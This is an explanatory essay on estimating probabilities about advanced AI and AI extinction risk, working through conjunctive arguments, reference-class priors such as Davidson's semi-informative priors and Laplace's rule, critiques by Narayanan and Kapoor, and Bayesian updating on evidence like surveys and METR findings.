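Errors in the estimates can go the other way too. AI Impacts warns of a "general factor of doom": people give suspiciously similar answers to a series of specific questions, perhaps because they are reporting their overall view each time. A pessimist who does this puts 90% on every stage without having thought about any of them, so dividing the question only makes the estimate look more rigorous.

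The opposite mistake to using too many stages is telling a detailed story without multiplying the probabilities of its details. Each detail makes a scenario easier to picture but less probable. A story with twelve details, each 80% likely given the ones before, has about a 7% chance of coming true in full. Experts make this mistake too. In a 1982 experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance of both a suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland, and gave a higher probability. Both events together can't be more probable than the suspension alone, because the suspension happens whenever both do.

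Yudkowsky and Soares's book includes a long story about how a superintelligence might kill everyone. In *Resources for Part II*, they write that the story isn't a prediction and that a few plausible choices are enough to make any particular path very unlikely. Their forecast rests on the claim that different paths lead to the same outcome. Readers who find the story convincing may still lack reasons to believe that claim, because the story describes only one path.

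### Distributions in place of single numbers

Carlsmith's 40% for a step is a best guess, and he might not have been surprised if 10% or 80% was nearer the truth. In *"Dissolving" AI Risk* (2022), Alex Bates tried to account for this uncertainty. He collected estimates for steps like Carlsmith's from people interested in AI risk and used them to give each step a range of possible values. He then drew a value for each step and multiplied the values together, repeating this thousands of times. A minority of draws gave a very high risk, but most gave a low one, because one low probability is enough to make the product low. Bates concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%, and gave a headline figure of 1.6%.

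The typical result can be far below the average. Suppose an argument has two steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. If these probabilities vary independently, their product is 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%. The median is 9% and the mean is 25%.

Critics replied that most decisions should be based on the mean. Someone who has to place one bet on this outcome, and can't find out which of the four cases is real, should treat it as 25% likely, the same figure they would get by using 50% for each step and ignoring the ranges. Bates's headline figure was a geometric mean, which gives less weight to the few high results.

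The other criticism is that drawing each step independently can combine an optimist's estimate for one step with a pessimist's for the next, which describes a view that perhaps nobody holds. Some underlying fact might instead make every step easy or every step hard. In that case, if the two steps in the example are always both 10% or both 90%, their product is either 1% or 81%, and the mean rises from 25% to 41%.

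## Choosing a starting probability for something that has never happened

Carlsmith gave a 65% probability to the first of his six steps, that people would be able to build highly capable AI agents by 2070. He couldn't get this figure by counting past cases, because nobody had built such agents before. An insurer, by contrast, can estimate the chance that a driver will crash this year by looking up how often similar drivers crashed in earlier years. Those drivers are the reference class, and the share of them who crashed is the base rate.

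Even the insurer has to decide which drivers count as similar. The driver belongs to many classes, such as people who live in her city and people who own her model of car, and each class has its own crash rate. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the reference class problem. A different choice might change the estimate for a driver by a fifth, but it can change an estimate about AI by a factor of fifty or more.

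### Which past cases resemble advanced AI

AGI resembles earlier inventions that scientists set out to make, but a list of successful inventions can't show how often a field fails. Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), lists 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields achieved, with a median time of 75 years. AI research is about 70 years old, so this comparison would suggest that AGI is close. Davidson acknowledges that the list is biased because it includes only successes.

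AGI might also change society as much as farming and industry did. Two such changes in roughly 10,000 years is a rate of one in 5,000 per year, or 0.2% per decade. Counting by technological progress instead of by years gives a much higher rate, because most of that progress is recent. Davidson counts this way and gets an upper limit of about one in 130 per year.

If a sceptic puts a new forecast in the class of past predictions that human-level AI was near, the base rate is bound to be zero. Every such prediction whose date has passed was wrong, but nobody would still be forecasting AGI if one had come true.

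To estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction, some people start from how often other species have gone extinct. If a typical mammal species lasts a million years, the base rate is about one in 10,000 per century. But they could also start from a much smaller class, the other human species that lived at the same time as ours, such as the Neanderthals, and all of those are extinct.

A forecaster can't use statistics to choose among these classes. Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning* that statistical tools can reduce the problem of choosing a class for people who make many predictions, but can't solve it for an individual case. An insurer with a million customers can check which ways of grouping them best predicted crashes. AGI will arrive once or never, so the forecaster has to judge which similarities matter.

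### What "that's too wild" means

Many people respond to forecasts of advanced AI by saying that such wild claims need very good arguments. Holden Karnofsky wrote in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) that this was his own first reaction. He had since come to put the chance of AI that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. When he wrote this, he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, which published several of the reports he relied on.

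Karnofsky interprets the "too wild" reaction as an appeal to a low prior. Suppose a founder says her start-up will be the next Google. A listener who can't find a flaw in her plan still doubts her, because almost no start-ups become anything like Google. The founder can then explain what makes her company different. Treating the reaction as a prior is helpful because they can also discuss whether the prior is sensible, which they can't do with a mere feeling that something is absurd.

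Karnofsky gave a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century in history. The prior closest to his own past doubts comes from counting centuries. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is about as long as the past, there will be 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in total. Only one can be the most important, so the prior for this century is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the prior falls below 1 in 10 million.

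This calculation treats the present century as a random draw from all centuries. Karnofsky replies that if billions of years lie ahead, people alive now are among the earliest humans, which makes it more plausible that their time is unusually important. He finds it reasonable to give a 10% chance that humanity will launch a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 100 centuries, which averages 1 in 1,000 per century. His estimate is still more than a hundred times higher than that. To justify the difference, he points to other ways the present is unusual. For example, the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and people built the first programmable electronic computer less than a century ago.

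The random-draw prior also does badly on cases with a known answer. In 1900, it would have given at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that humans would first reach the Moon in the next hundred years. Such a low prior is a reason to ask for evidence, but fairly ordinary evidence about rockets would have been enough to overcome it.

Another difficulty is that the prior applies to much more than the arrival of AI. Karnofsky's 15–30% includes a two-thirds chance that the technology arrives this century, at least a 50% chance that humans then stop being the main force in world events, and at least a 50% chance that whatever replaces them can create a stable galactic civilisation. Multiplying the first two gives 33%, and multiplying all three gives 17%. A sceptic could dismiss the galactic civilisation and still expect AI to automate research by 2100.

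### Growth, hype and missing experts

Another argument for a low prior is based on economic growth. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for about two centuries, while the AI that Karnofsky describes might make it grow by 100% a year or more. If such a change were close, growth should arguably be speeding up already, and in 2021 it wasn't. He finds this argument reasonable, and it makes him especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier.

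Karnofsky's main reply is that growth looks steady only over the last two centuries. Over thousands of years it has mostly accelerated, and one model that extends the acceleration gives "explosive" growth, meaning more than 30% a year, between 2043 and 2065. At 3% a year the economy doubles in about 23 years, and at 30% in less than three. The model fits the industrial revolution poorly, and he uses it only to argue that explosive growth shouldn't get a tiny prior. This is the reference class problem again, since the prior depends on whether we use the last 200 years or the last 10,000. The growth prior is also more relevant to AI's economic effects than to its capabilities, because AI could outperform the best researchers for some time before the growth figures showed it.

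Karnofsky also considers the complaint that AI has been "just around the corner" for decades. A historical review by Open Philanthropy found that excitement about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts discussed it as a medium-term possibility afterwards. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial software for narrow tasks. The record therefore looks more like one wave of failed predictions than decades of them, which makes it weaker evidence against a new forecast.

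Karnofsky objects to most of these priors because they would rule out too much. Some people presumably do live in the most important century, he argues, and a habit of reasoning that would reliably convince them otherwise is dangerous. His companion essay, *AI Timelines*, applies the same objection to waiting until hundreds or thousands of experts agree, as they do about climate change. No established field studied when transformative AI would arrive, and he thought there might not be time to wait for one. He and his colleagues had published their arguments and paid for outside reviews, partly in the hope of finding a fatal flaw, and had not found one.

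This is a good argument against dismissing a claim merely because it sounds wild, but it is less convincing as a reason to believe the claim, because the search for flaws may have been one-sided. Nuño Sempere, in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, notes that a small, intelligent community has spent years developing arguments that AI is dangerous, while no comparable community has spent that time looking for counterarguments. A colleague in his forecasting group, Samotsvety, compared this to Christian apologetics, where full-time apologists outnumber full-time opponents and so will have a reply to every common objection whether or not they are right. Sempere's doubts are about near-certainty, and he still puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 10%.

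### A prior from years of failure

Karnofsky's remaining prior comes from Davidson, who asked what a person should believe if they had been isolated since AI research began in 1956 and in that time had heard only how much effort had gone into it and that AGI did not yet exist.

The method starts from a question posed by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how likely the sun is to rise again if a person knows only that it has risen on each of N days. Laplace assumed that the sun has a fixed but unknown chance p of rising each day, and that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely at first. For a given p, the probability of N sunrises in a row is p^N, so after seeing them the person should weight each value of p by p^N. The probability of another sunrise is the weighted average of p, which is ∫p^(N+1)dp ÷ ∫p^N dp, with both integrals running from 0 to 1. This equals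 (N+1)/(N+2).

Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains the result more simply. The result is the same as if the person had already watched two imaginary days, one with a sunrise and one without, and counted them along with the real ones.

To apply Laplace's rule to AGI, treat each year of research as a trial, with a year without AGI taking the place of a sunrise. After n years without AGI, the rule gives a 1/(n+2) chance of AGI in the next year. There had been 70 such years by the end of 2026, so the chance for 2027 is 1 in 72. The chance that all of the next ten years pass without AGI is 71/72 × 72/73 × ... × 80/81. Each denominator cancels the next numerator, leaving 71/81, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 10/81, or about 12%.

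That figure is too high because the rule starts from an absurd probability. Applied in 1956, it would have given researchers a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. The result also depends on the length of a trial, which is arbitrary. If a trial lasts a month instead of a year, the chance of success in the first ten years rises to 99%.

Davidson fixes this by choosing a more sensible chance for the first year. A chance of 1 in 300 is like having already watched 300 imaginary years, one of them successful. After 70 real years of failure, the chance for the next year is 1 in 370. The chance that the next ten years all fail is 369/370 × 370/371 × ... × 378/379, or 369/379. The chance of success within those ten years is therefore 10/379, or about 2.6%.

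In general, if the first-year chance is 1/N, the chance of success within k years after n failures is k/(N + n + k − 1). For the ten years from 2027 to 2036 this gives:

| Chance in the first year | Chance in 2027 | Chance by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1 in 72 | 12.3% |
| 1 in 50 | 1 in 120 | 7.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 170 | 5.6% |
| 1 in 300 | 1 in 370 | 2.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,070 | 0.9% |

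The formula assumes one imaginary success. Davidson's framework allows other numbers, and the more imaginary successes it assumes, the more slowly failures lower the estimate. Suppose the first-year chance is 1 in 100. After a hundred years of failure, the estimate falls to 1 in 200 if there was one imaginary success in a hundred imaginary years, but only to 1 in 110 if there were ten in a thousand. Using ten makes sense only for someone who was already confident about how hard AGI is.

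Seventy years of failure to build AGI is weaker evidence than it sounds. It lowers an initial estimate of 1 in 300 only to 1 in 370, because someone who started with that estimate never expected quick success. In this framework, anyone whose estimate is now very low must have believed from the beginning that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

The result depends mostly on the first-year chance, which Davidson chooses by going back to reference classes. He thinks the most relevant class is ambitious technologies that a serious field is trying to build, which gives him anything from 1 in 50 to 1 in 300, with a lower bound of 1 in 3,000. Technologies that transform society give the upper bound of 1 in 130. Well-known mathematical conjectures have the best data, with about 1 in 170 solved per year, but he thinks proving a conjecture is the least similar to building AGI. He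 settles on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with a central estimate of 1 in 300, and calls all the arguments for these numbers fairly weak.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* objected that the idea of a "first trial" at building AGI makes no sense, and called the prior useless. Nobody in 1956 made a complete attempt that could have succeeded, but the assumption can still be judged by its consequences, as Davidson does. A first-year chance of 1 in 300 implies a 25% chance of success within the first 100 years of research and 50% within 299. A person can ask whether those figures are reasonable without thinking of each year as a trial.

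Applying the prior to other technologies is also a useful check. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* suggested mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality, and medicine that extends lives faster than people age. If ten such projects each had a 2.6% chance of success in the next decade, we would expect about a quarter of a success in total, which seems believable. Laplace's 12.3% would give more than one success per decade, which seems too high.

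### Counting researchers or computation

A calendar year is a poor measure of effort if the field is growing, so Davidson also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI. He estimated that this total was growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research in general, so a year of AI research contained about two and a half times as many trials as a year of American research in general.

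This multiplies past failures as well as future attempts, but the estimate still goes up. In the example above, the next ten years now count as about 25 ordinary years, and the 70 failed years as about 174. The chance of success is roughly 25/(300 + 174 + 24), or 5%, nearly double the earlier 2.6%. It rises because the multiplier applies to the whole numerator but not to the initial 300, so past failures are still only about a third of the denominator. If the first-year chance had been much higher, the extra failures would have mattered more.

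Defining trials by computation raised the estimate further. In this version, a trial is a 1% increase in the most computation ever used to train an AI system. Davidson expected many such increases by 2036 because computation was getting cheaper and companies were spending more on it. He also gave half the weight in this version to the possibility that serious attempts began only recently, when computers became powerful enough, which would remove most past failures from the count.

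His central estimates of the probability of AGI by 2036 were 4% when he measured by calendar years, 8% by researchers and 15% by computation. His overall estimate, which allowed some probability that AGI is impossible, was 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%.

Those figures date from March 2021. Anyone repeating the calculation now would need new data on researchers and computation, and would have six fewer years before the deadline. More importantly, the method deliberately ignores what AI systems can do. Davidson thought in 2021 that this made its near-term estimates too high, because AI systems were then so far from AGI. The same omission could now make them too low. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 relies almost entirely on evidence that this prior leaves out. Davidson has since moved on to how progress might accelerate. Forethought's *Tom Davidson* page lists a September 2026 article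 arguing that data shortages will slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent one.

### The case against any number

Davidson treats weak reference classes as better than none. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) disagree when it comes to human extinction from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that none of them works in this case.

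An inductive estimate is based on how often similar events, called the reference class, have happened in the past. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no reference class is perfect, but think extinction from AI is much further from past experience than even unusual political events are. Animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents don't show whether anyone can build superintelligence or keep control of it.

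A deductive estimate relies on a theory of how the event would come about. For asteroids, scientists can use records of thousands of small impacts to estimate how often large ones occur, and they can use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. No comparable theory exists for AI. Some forecasters assume that AGI will need about as much computation as a human brain, but this is much less certain than the theory for asteroids, and it doesn't address whether people could control AGI.

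That leaves subjective estimates, which rest on the forecaster's judgement. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on other questions, gave a median of 0.38%. The expert at the 75th percentile said 12%, at least a hundred times the figure given by the superforecaster at the 25th percentile. These differences remained after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another.

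Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record can't show whether a forecaster overrates rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only 1% of events, and only slightly on those. Under logarithmic scoring, their averages differ by around 1 in 10,000, which luck easily hides. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score higher. With the Brier score, which is based on squared errors, it would take about a trillion.

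The calculation is right for the case they describe, but that case makes detection unusually hard. The forecasters rate different sets of events, so luck on the ordinary events adds noise to the comparison. If they rated the same events, their scores would differ only on the rare ones, and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough. Detection is easier still if we look only at the rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events whose real probability is one in a million. If she were right, the chance that none of them would happen would be only about 5%, so seeing none happen would be good evidence that her estimates are too high.

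Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore wrong to call this kind of error undetectable in general. Their conclusion still holds for human extinction, because nobody has 300 similar risks to test a forecaster on. Waiting won't help much either. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, points out that if humanity survives to 2100, this will hardly show whether 3% or 0.4% was the better estimate of the risk, since survival has a 97% probability on one view and 99.6% on the other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well overall on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, so short-term accuracy hasn't separated the two groups either.

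Narayanan and Kapoor say that forecasts of AI milestones are more achievable and meaningful, as long as the milestone is clearly defined and matters outside a test. People are therefore mistaken when they cite the essay against all AI forecasting. Its argument doesn't rule out giving a probability to the claim about AI researchers in 2027.

### Unreliable in both directions

An employee of the forecasting site Metaculus replied that people who refuse to give probabilities still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk, and it is fair to ask by how much. Numbers also make changes in opinion easier to follow. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. Their estimate rose to 45% by late January and reached 70% on 11 February, while newspapers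 were still publishing confident articles on both sides. The invasion began on 24 February.

The Ukraine example shows that probabilities can be useful for an event that happens only once. It isn't much help with extinction, because forecasters of the invasion could draw on many earlier wars and daily news, and they soon learned whether they were right. The point about vague forecasts is stronger, because a government that ignores a risk is acting as though the risk were small, even if no one has written down a number.

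In a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, a reader made the related objection that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either. The reader added that policies should work reasonably well whether the risk turns out to be high or negligible. The objection seems right, because showing that an estimate of 10% has no good basis doesn't make 0.01% any better founded. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the essay that people who want to restrict others' freedom have to justify their estimates first, but that is a claim about political legitimacy, and someone could accept it without thinking the risk is low.

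Someone who says "you can't predict that" may only want stronger evidence before they change their mind, which is often reasonable. The forecaster can ask whether that is what they mean and, if so, what evidence would be enough.

They may instead know of a specific limit to prediction. For example, small errors in measuring the atmosphere grow so quickly that nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day several months ahead. Anyone who claims such a limit has to argue for it, and it applies only to certain questions. A meteorologist who can't say months ahead whether it will rain in London on 14 July still knows that July will be warmer than January.

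Or they may mean that the whole subject can't be forecast. People sometimes call this Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risks with known odds from uncertainty that nobody can measure. The label helps explain why discussions of AI go wrong. According to Richard Ngo's *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, many people think the methods behind claims about AI risk can't justify them, not just that they haven't done so yet. But one commenter on the piece warns that the label wrongly suggests that nothing can reduce the uncertainty.

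Claiming that a subject can't be forecast is much harder to defend than asking for evidence or showing that forecasts of it are limited. A person who says that nobody can forecast superintelligence would presumably refuse to bet at even odds that it will arrive next Tuesday. If so, they have already made a forecast, and the remaining disagreement is about the limits of such judgements.

### Setting a prior in practice

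A forecaster who needs a starting probability can do the following:

1. Write down several reference classes before calculating anything, including at least one that an opponent would choose. Otherwise it is too easy to keep looking until a class gives the expected answer.
2. Use the same milestone and the same dates for all of them. A base rate for economic transformations can't be compared directly with one for inventions, because an invention may exist for decades before it transforms anything.
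3. Try the method on other cases, such as the Moon landing or immersive virtual reality, and change it if the results are silly.
4. Allow for the method being wrong. Sempere distinguishes the probability that a model gives from the probability a person should hold after considering everything. If a model gives 80%, the forecaster has 70% confidence in it, and would otherwise say 10%, the overall figure is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 10%, or 59%.
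5. Keep a note of what the prior already includes. Davidson's prior uses the failures since 1956, so a forecaster who starts from it can't then cite "seventy years of failure" as new evidence. If the prior counts computation, its rapid growth has already raised the estimate once.
6. Report the spread along with the central figure. In the calendar-year calculation, a first-year chance of 1 in 50 gives 7.8% by the end of 2036, 1 in 300 gives 2.6%, and the 1 in 5,000 from farming and industry gives 0.2%. The forecaster could write "about 3%, with defensible reference classes giving anything from 0.2% to 8%", which tells readers how much of the answer depends on the choice of class.

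## Working out how far new evidence should move the estimate

A forecaster who reasons only from the years of failure since 1956 might give AGI about a 3% chance of arriving by the end of 2036. The forecaster still has to account for what AI systems can do. For each piece of evidence, the forecaster estimates the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

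The calculation is easiest in odds. A probability of 20% means one chance for and four against, or odds of 1:4. Write P(H | E) for the probability of a claim H given the evidence E. Bayes's theorem states that P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) ÷ P(E). The same formula holds for "not H", and dividing the first by the second cancels P(E):

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = P(H) / P(not H) × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

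The posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. In the earlier example, the evaluator's report was 75% probable if the claim about AI researchers was true and 25% probable if it was false, so the likelihood ratio is 3. Multiplying prior odds of 1:4 by 3 gives posterior odds of 3:4, or a probability of 43%, the same answer we got by counting futures.

The odds form also shows how strong the evidence has to be to reach a given level of confidence:

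| Prior | Prior odds | Ratio needed for 50% | Ratio needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1:499 | 499 | 4,491 |
| 1% | 1:99 | 99 | 891 |
| 3% | 3:97 | 32 | 291 |
| 10% | 1:9 | 9 | 81 |

Two people can agree completely about the evidence and still disagree about the claim. If both accept a likelihood ratio of 9, the one who started at 10% moves to 50%, and the one who started at 1% moves to about 8%. Arguing more about the evidence won't resolve their disagreement, so they should revisit the reference classes behind their starting estimates.

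### How extraordinary is extraordinary?

People often respond to forecasts of superintelligence by saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularized this maxim in 1979, while discussing levitation and alien visitors, but never defined "extraordinary". Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, traces the idea to eighteenth-century arguments about miracles, especially David Hume's. Hume argued that a miracle contradicts the uniform experience behind a law of nature, so the testimony for it must outweigh all of that experience. Laplace later called an event extraordinary if it belongs to a very small class, such as drawing the only black ball from an urn of a million. In the 1970s, the sociologist Marcello Truzzi demanded "extraordinary proof" and defined the extraordinary as the unexpected. Deming rejects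 this definition because what is unexpected depends on the observer.

Deming prefers Hume's sense, in which a claim is extraordinary only if a huge number of observations show its exact opposite, and extraordinary evidence is just a larger number of observations. If people have seen lead fall a million times, it takes a million and one sightings of floating lead to establish that it floats. A claim that is merely new, or that most experts reject, isn't extraordinary in this sense. Nobody could refute the first aeroplane designers by pointing to falling stones, because stones have no engines or wings.

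The point about novelty is sound, and it applies to AI. A superintelligence isn't comparable to floating lead just because nobody has built one. But Deming is wrong to count observations, because some are much stronger evidence than others. Suppose a laboratory would report floating lead by mistake only once in a hundred tests. Its report then has a likelihood ratio of about 100, and three such reports, if their errors are independent, have a ratio of about a million, which is enough to bring a one-in-a-million claim to even odds. He also argues that changing a single feature of an experiment makes earlier failures irrelevant, but some changes, such as repainting a machine, give no reason to disregard its past failures.

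In odds form, the maxim means that the lower the prior, the higher the likelihood ratio has to be. A forecast with a prior of 1% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99 to reach 50%, which is demanding but achievable.

Evidence strong enough to move an estimate a long way may not be hard to find. In *Strong Evidence is Common*, the AI safety researcher Mark Xu gives the example of telling a stranger his name. The prior odds that a given person is called Mark Xu are, generously, one to a million. After hearing the name, the stranger would probably bet at 20:1 that it matches the one on Xu's driving licence, so hearing it had a likelihood ratio of about 20 million. Xu suspects that people who apply Bayes's theorem explicitly are too reluctant to use such large numbers.

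Laplace's urn helps to show when such large updates are justified. Suppose the urn holds one black ball and 999,999 white ones, and a witness misreports one draw in a thousand. If he says he drew the black ball, he is almost certainly wrong, because a million draws would produce about one black ball and a thousand white ones that he calls black. Now suppose the balls are numbered, and he says he drew number 482,193. That draw was just as improbable beforehand, but he is 99.9% likely to be right, because a mistaken witness was unlikely to pick that number out of all the others. Xu's name is like the numbered ball. A forecaster who says that AI will replace researchers by 2027 is more like the witness who says "black", because a mistaken forecaster could easily say the same thing. Even a sincere forecast therefore can't justify an update of anything like 20 million to one.

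*Weak Evidence is Common*, a partly joking reply, describes someone asking the writer whether he is evil and being told "no". The answer has a likelihood ratio of less than 2, because most evil people would also say no.

### What the rival view predicts

A common mistake is to ask only whether a finding is consistent with the claim. Clearer Thinking, a site that teaches reasoning, gives the example of someone who suspects Molly of cheating. Her watch is consistent with cheating, but she is equally likely to wear one if she is honest, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the watch isn't evidence either way.

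With AI forecasts the mistake is harder to spot, because "the claim is false" covers several different futures. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 40% in 2028–2030, and 40% later or never. Then a report of faster research appears, which had a 60% chance of appearing if the milestone comes in 2027, 50% if it comes in 2028–2030, and 10% otherwise. Someone who compares 2027 only with "later or never" gets a ratio of 6 and moves from 20% to 60%. But if 2027 is wrong, the report's average probability is 30%, so the correct ratio is 2 and the estimate for 2027 should rise only to 33%. The estimate for 2028–2030 rises to 56%. The report is strong evidence against "later or never" but only moderate evidence for 2027, because it was almost as likely to appear if the milestone comes in 2028–2030.

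How far someone moves also depends on what they already expected. When METR reported in late 2026 that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that he had made only minor updates, because he had made the major ones earlier. This can be reasonable. If someone who thinks a conclusion is 40% likely had given a finding a 90% chance of appearing, its appearance can raise their estimate to at most 44%, because it rules out only a tenth of the possibilities they had considered. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz reports that Kokotajlo had given the acceleration about a 4% chance, so it could move Kokotajlo much further. But even a surprising result leaves the odds unchanged if it was equally unlikely on every view.

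### Counting one finding several times

Because likelihood ratios multiply, modest findings can easily add up to an overwhelming case even when they all come from one source. Several well-known charts of AI progress use METR's time horizon, and Naam objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts of a coming takeoff often rest on this one concept and data set. If the measure is misleading, every forecast that relies on it is affected.

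Suppose a forecaster starts at 10%, or odds of 1:9, and reads three forecasts of early automation, each of which would have a likelihood ratio of 3 on its own. Treating them as independent gives a combined ratio of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, which raises the odds to 3:1, or 75%. If all three repeat the same measurement, the combined ratio is still 3 and the estimate is 25%. If the second and third add some analysis of their own, each might contribute a further factor of 1.2, giving a combined ratio of 4.32 and an estimate of about 32%.

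The right method is to take the findings in order and estimate how probable each one was if the claim is true and how probable it was if the claim is false, given everything already counted. Once the first forecast is known, a second one from the same data is about equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so it should barely move the estimate.

A forecaster can also count evidence twice by using it in the prior and again in the update. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guards against this in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), where "SWE" means software engineering. He notes that AI speeds up AI research as it becomes more useful, but adds in a footnote that he mustn't count this as a new reason to shorten his forecasts, because they already assumed that progress would speed up as full automation approached. The speedup would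 be new evidence only if it were greater or came earlier than he had assumed.

### Results that somebody selected

A company can mislead people with true results by choosing which ones to publish. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of an impressive result on any test if a claim about its ability is true, and a 20% chance if the claim is false. Three impressive results in three tests are then about 16 times as likely if the claim is true (2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5). But if the company ran twenty tests and published its best three, the results show only that at least three tests went well. That is almost certain if the claim is true and 79% likely if it is false, so the ratio falls to about 1.3. Readers who don't know how many tests the company ran can't tell which ratio to use.

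The people who answer a survey can be a selected group too. In spring 2026 Anthropic reported that staff using its model Claude Mythos Preview estimated their productivity gain at about fourfold on average. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* points out that the survey was informal and leaned towards the heaviest users of AI. It adds that METR had found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. METR (2026) similarly judged that the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about overall risk, because of its size, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

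In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), Greenblatt took a fourfold productivity gain to mean that staff with AI got as much done as they would without AI if they worked four times faster at everything. If he came to believe that, he would cut his median estimate of the time until there is an AI that companies would give up their human software engineers to keep from four years to about 1.3. His best guess was a gain of about 1.55 times, so he didn't move nearly that far. His evidence was a survey reporting a fourfold gain. If such a survey were 80% likely given a real fourfold gain and 40% likely given a much smaller one, its likelihood ratio would be only 2.

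Saying in advance how a result would change the estimate is good practice, because once the result is known, it is hard to judge fairly how surprising it was.

### When missing evidence counts

A lack of evidence counts against a claim if the evidence would probably have appeared by now were the claim true. Suppose a rumour says that a company has secretly automated its research, a forecaster gives it 20%, and nobody has confirmed it. If the rumour is true, there is a 60% chance that employees would have confirmed it by now. If it is false, there is a 10% chance that someone would have produced a convincing false confirmation. The silence is therefore 40% likely if the rumour is true and 90% likely if it is false. The ratio is 0.44, so the estimate falls from 20% to 10%. If the rumour is only a day old and hardly anyone would have spoken up yet either way, the silence should barely change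 the estimate.

The same reasoning applies to a milestone that hasn't arrived. Suppose a forecaster gives it a 24% chance of arriving in 2027, spread evenly over the twelve months. After six months without it, half of that 24% is gone, and the remaining chance for the year is 12/(12 + 76), or about 14%. But if the forecaster had put the whole 24% in the last three months, the estimate should still be 24% in July. Anyone who says in July that the forecast is failing needs to check how the forecaster spread the 24% over the year.

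### Two people at 50%

The economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the balance of the evidence (how far it favours one side) from its weight (how much of it there is), and a probability expresses only the balance.

Suppose two people are estimating the chance that the next AI model will beat a trend line. One has seen no earlier results and says 50%. The other has seen 98, of which 49 beat the line, and also says 50%. If the next model beats it, then by Laplace's rule the first person should give the following model a two-thirds chance, while the second should move only to 51/101, or about 50.5%.

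A claim that can come true only once is slightly different, because two people who start at 50% and agree on the likelihood ratio must end up with the same estimate. How much they already know affects the ratio instead. Suppose an AI system finishes a week-long research project without help. A newcomer might think this is four times as probable if automation is close as if it isn't, and so move from 50% to 80%. Someone who has followed a dozen similar projects would have expected the result either way, so they might use a ratio of 1.1 and move to 52%.

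In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues reported that their forecasts had hardly changed but that they felt somewhat more confident, because they had added two new methods and improved their evidence. In Keynes's terms, the weight of their evidence had grown while its balance had stayed about the same. Three months later, they moved their forecasts for a Superhuman AI Researcher forward to 2027 because of METR's finding. They called that degree of acceleration very unexpected, and even Kokotajlo, who expected the milestone soonest, had previously given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. More evidence usually makes an estimate steadier, but their evidence had not included direct measurements from inside a leading company, which turned out to matter a great deal. A forecaster who writes "50%" could usefully add which result would change that estimate most, and what the new estimate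 would be.

### Greenblatt's revision after GPT-5

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt thought there was about a 25% chance that AI could fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029, and about a 50% chance by the start of 2033. He thought there were fairly good reasons to expect very fast progress in 2025. For example, AI systems might have a time horizon of eight hours at a 50% success rate on METR's tasks by August.

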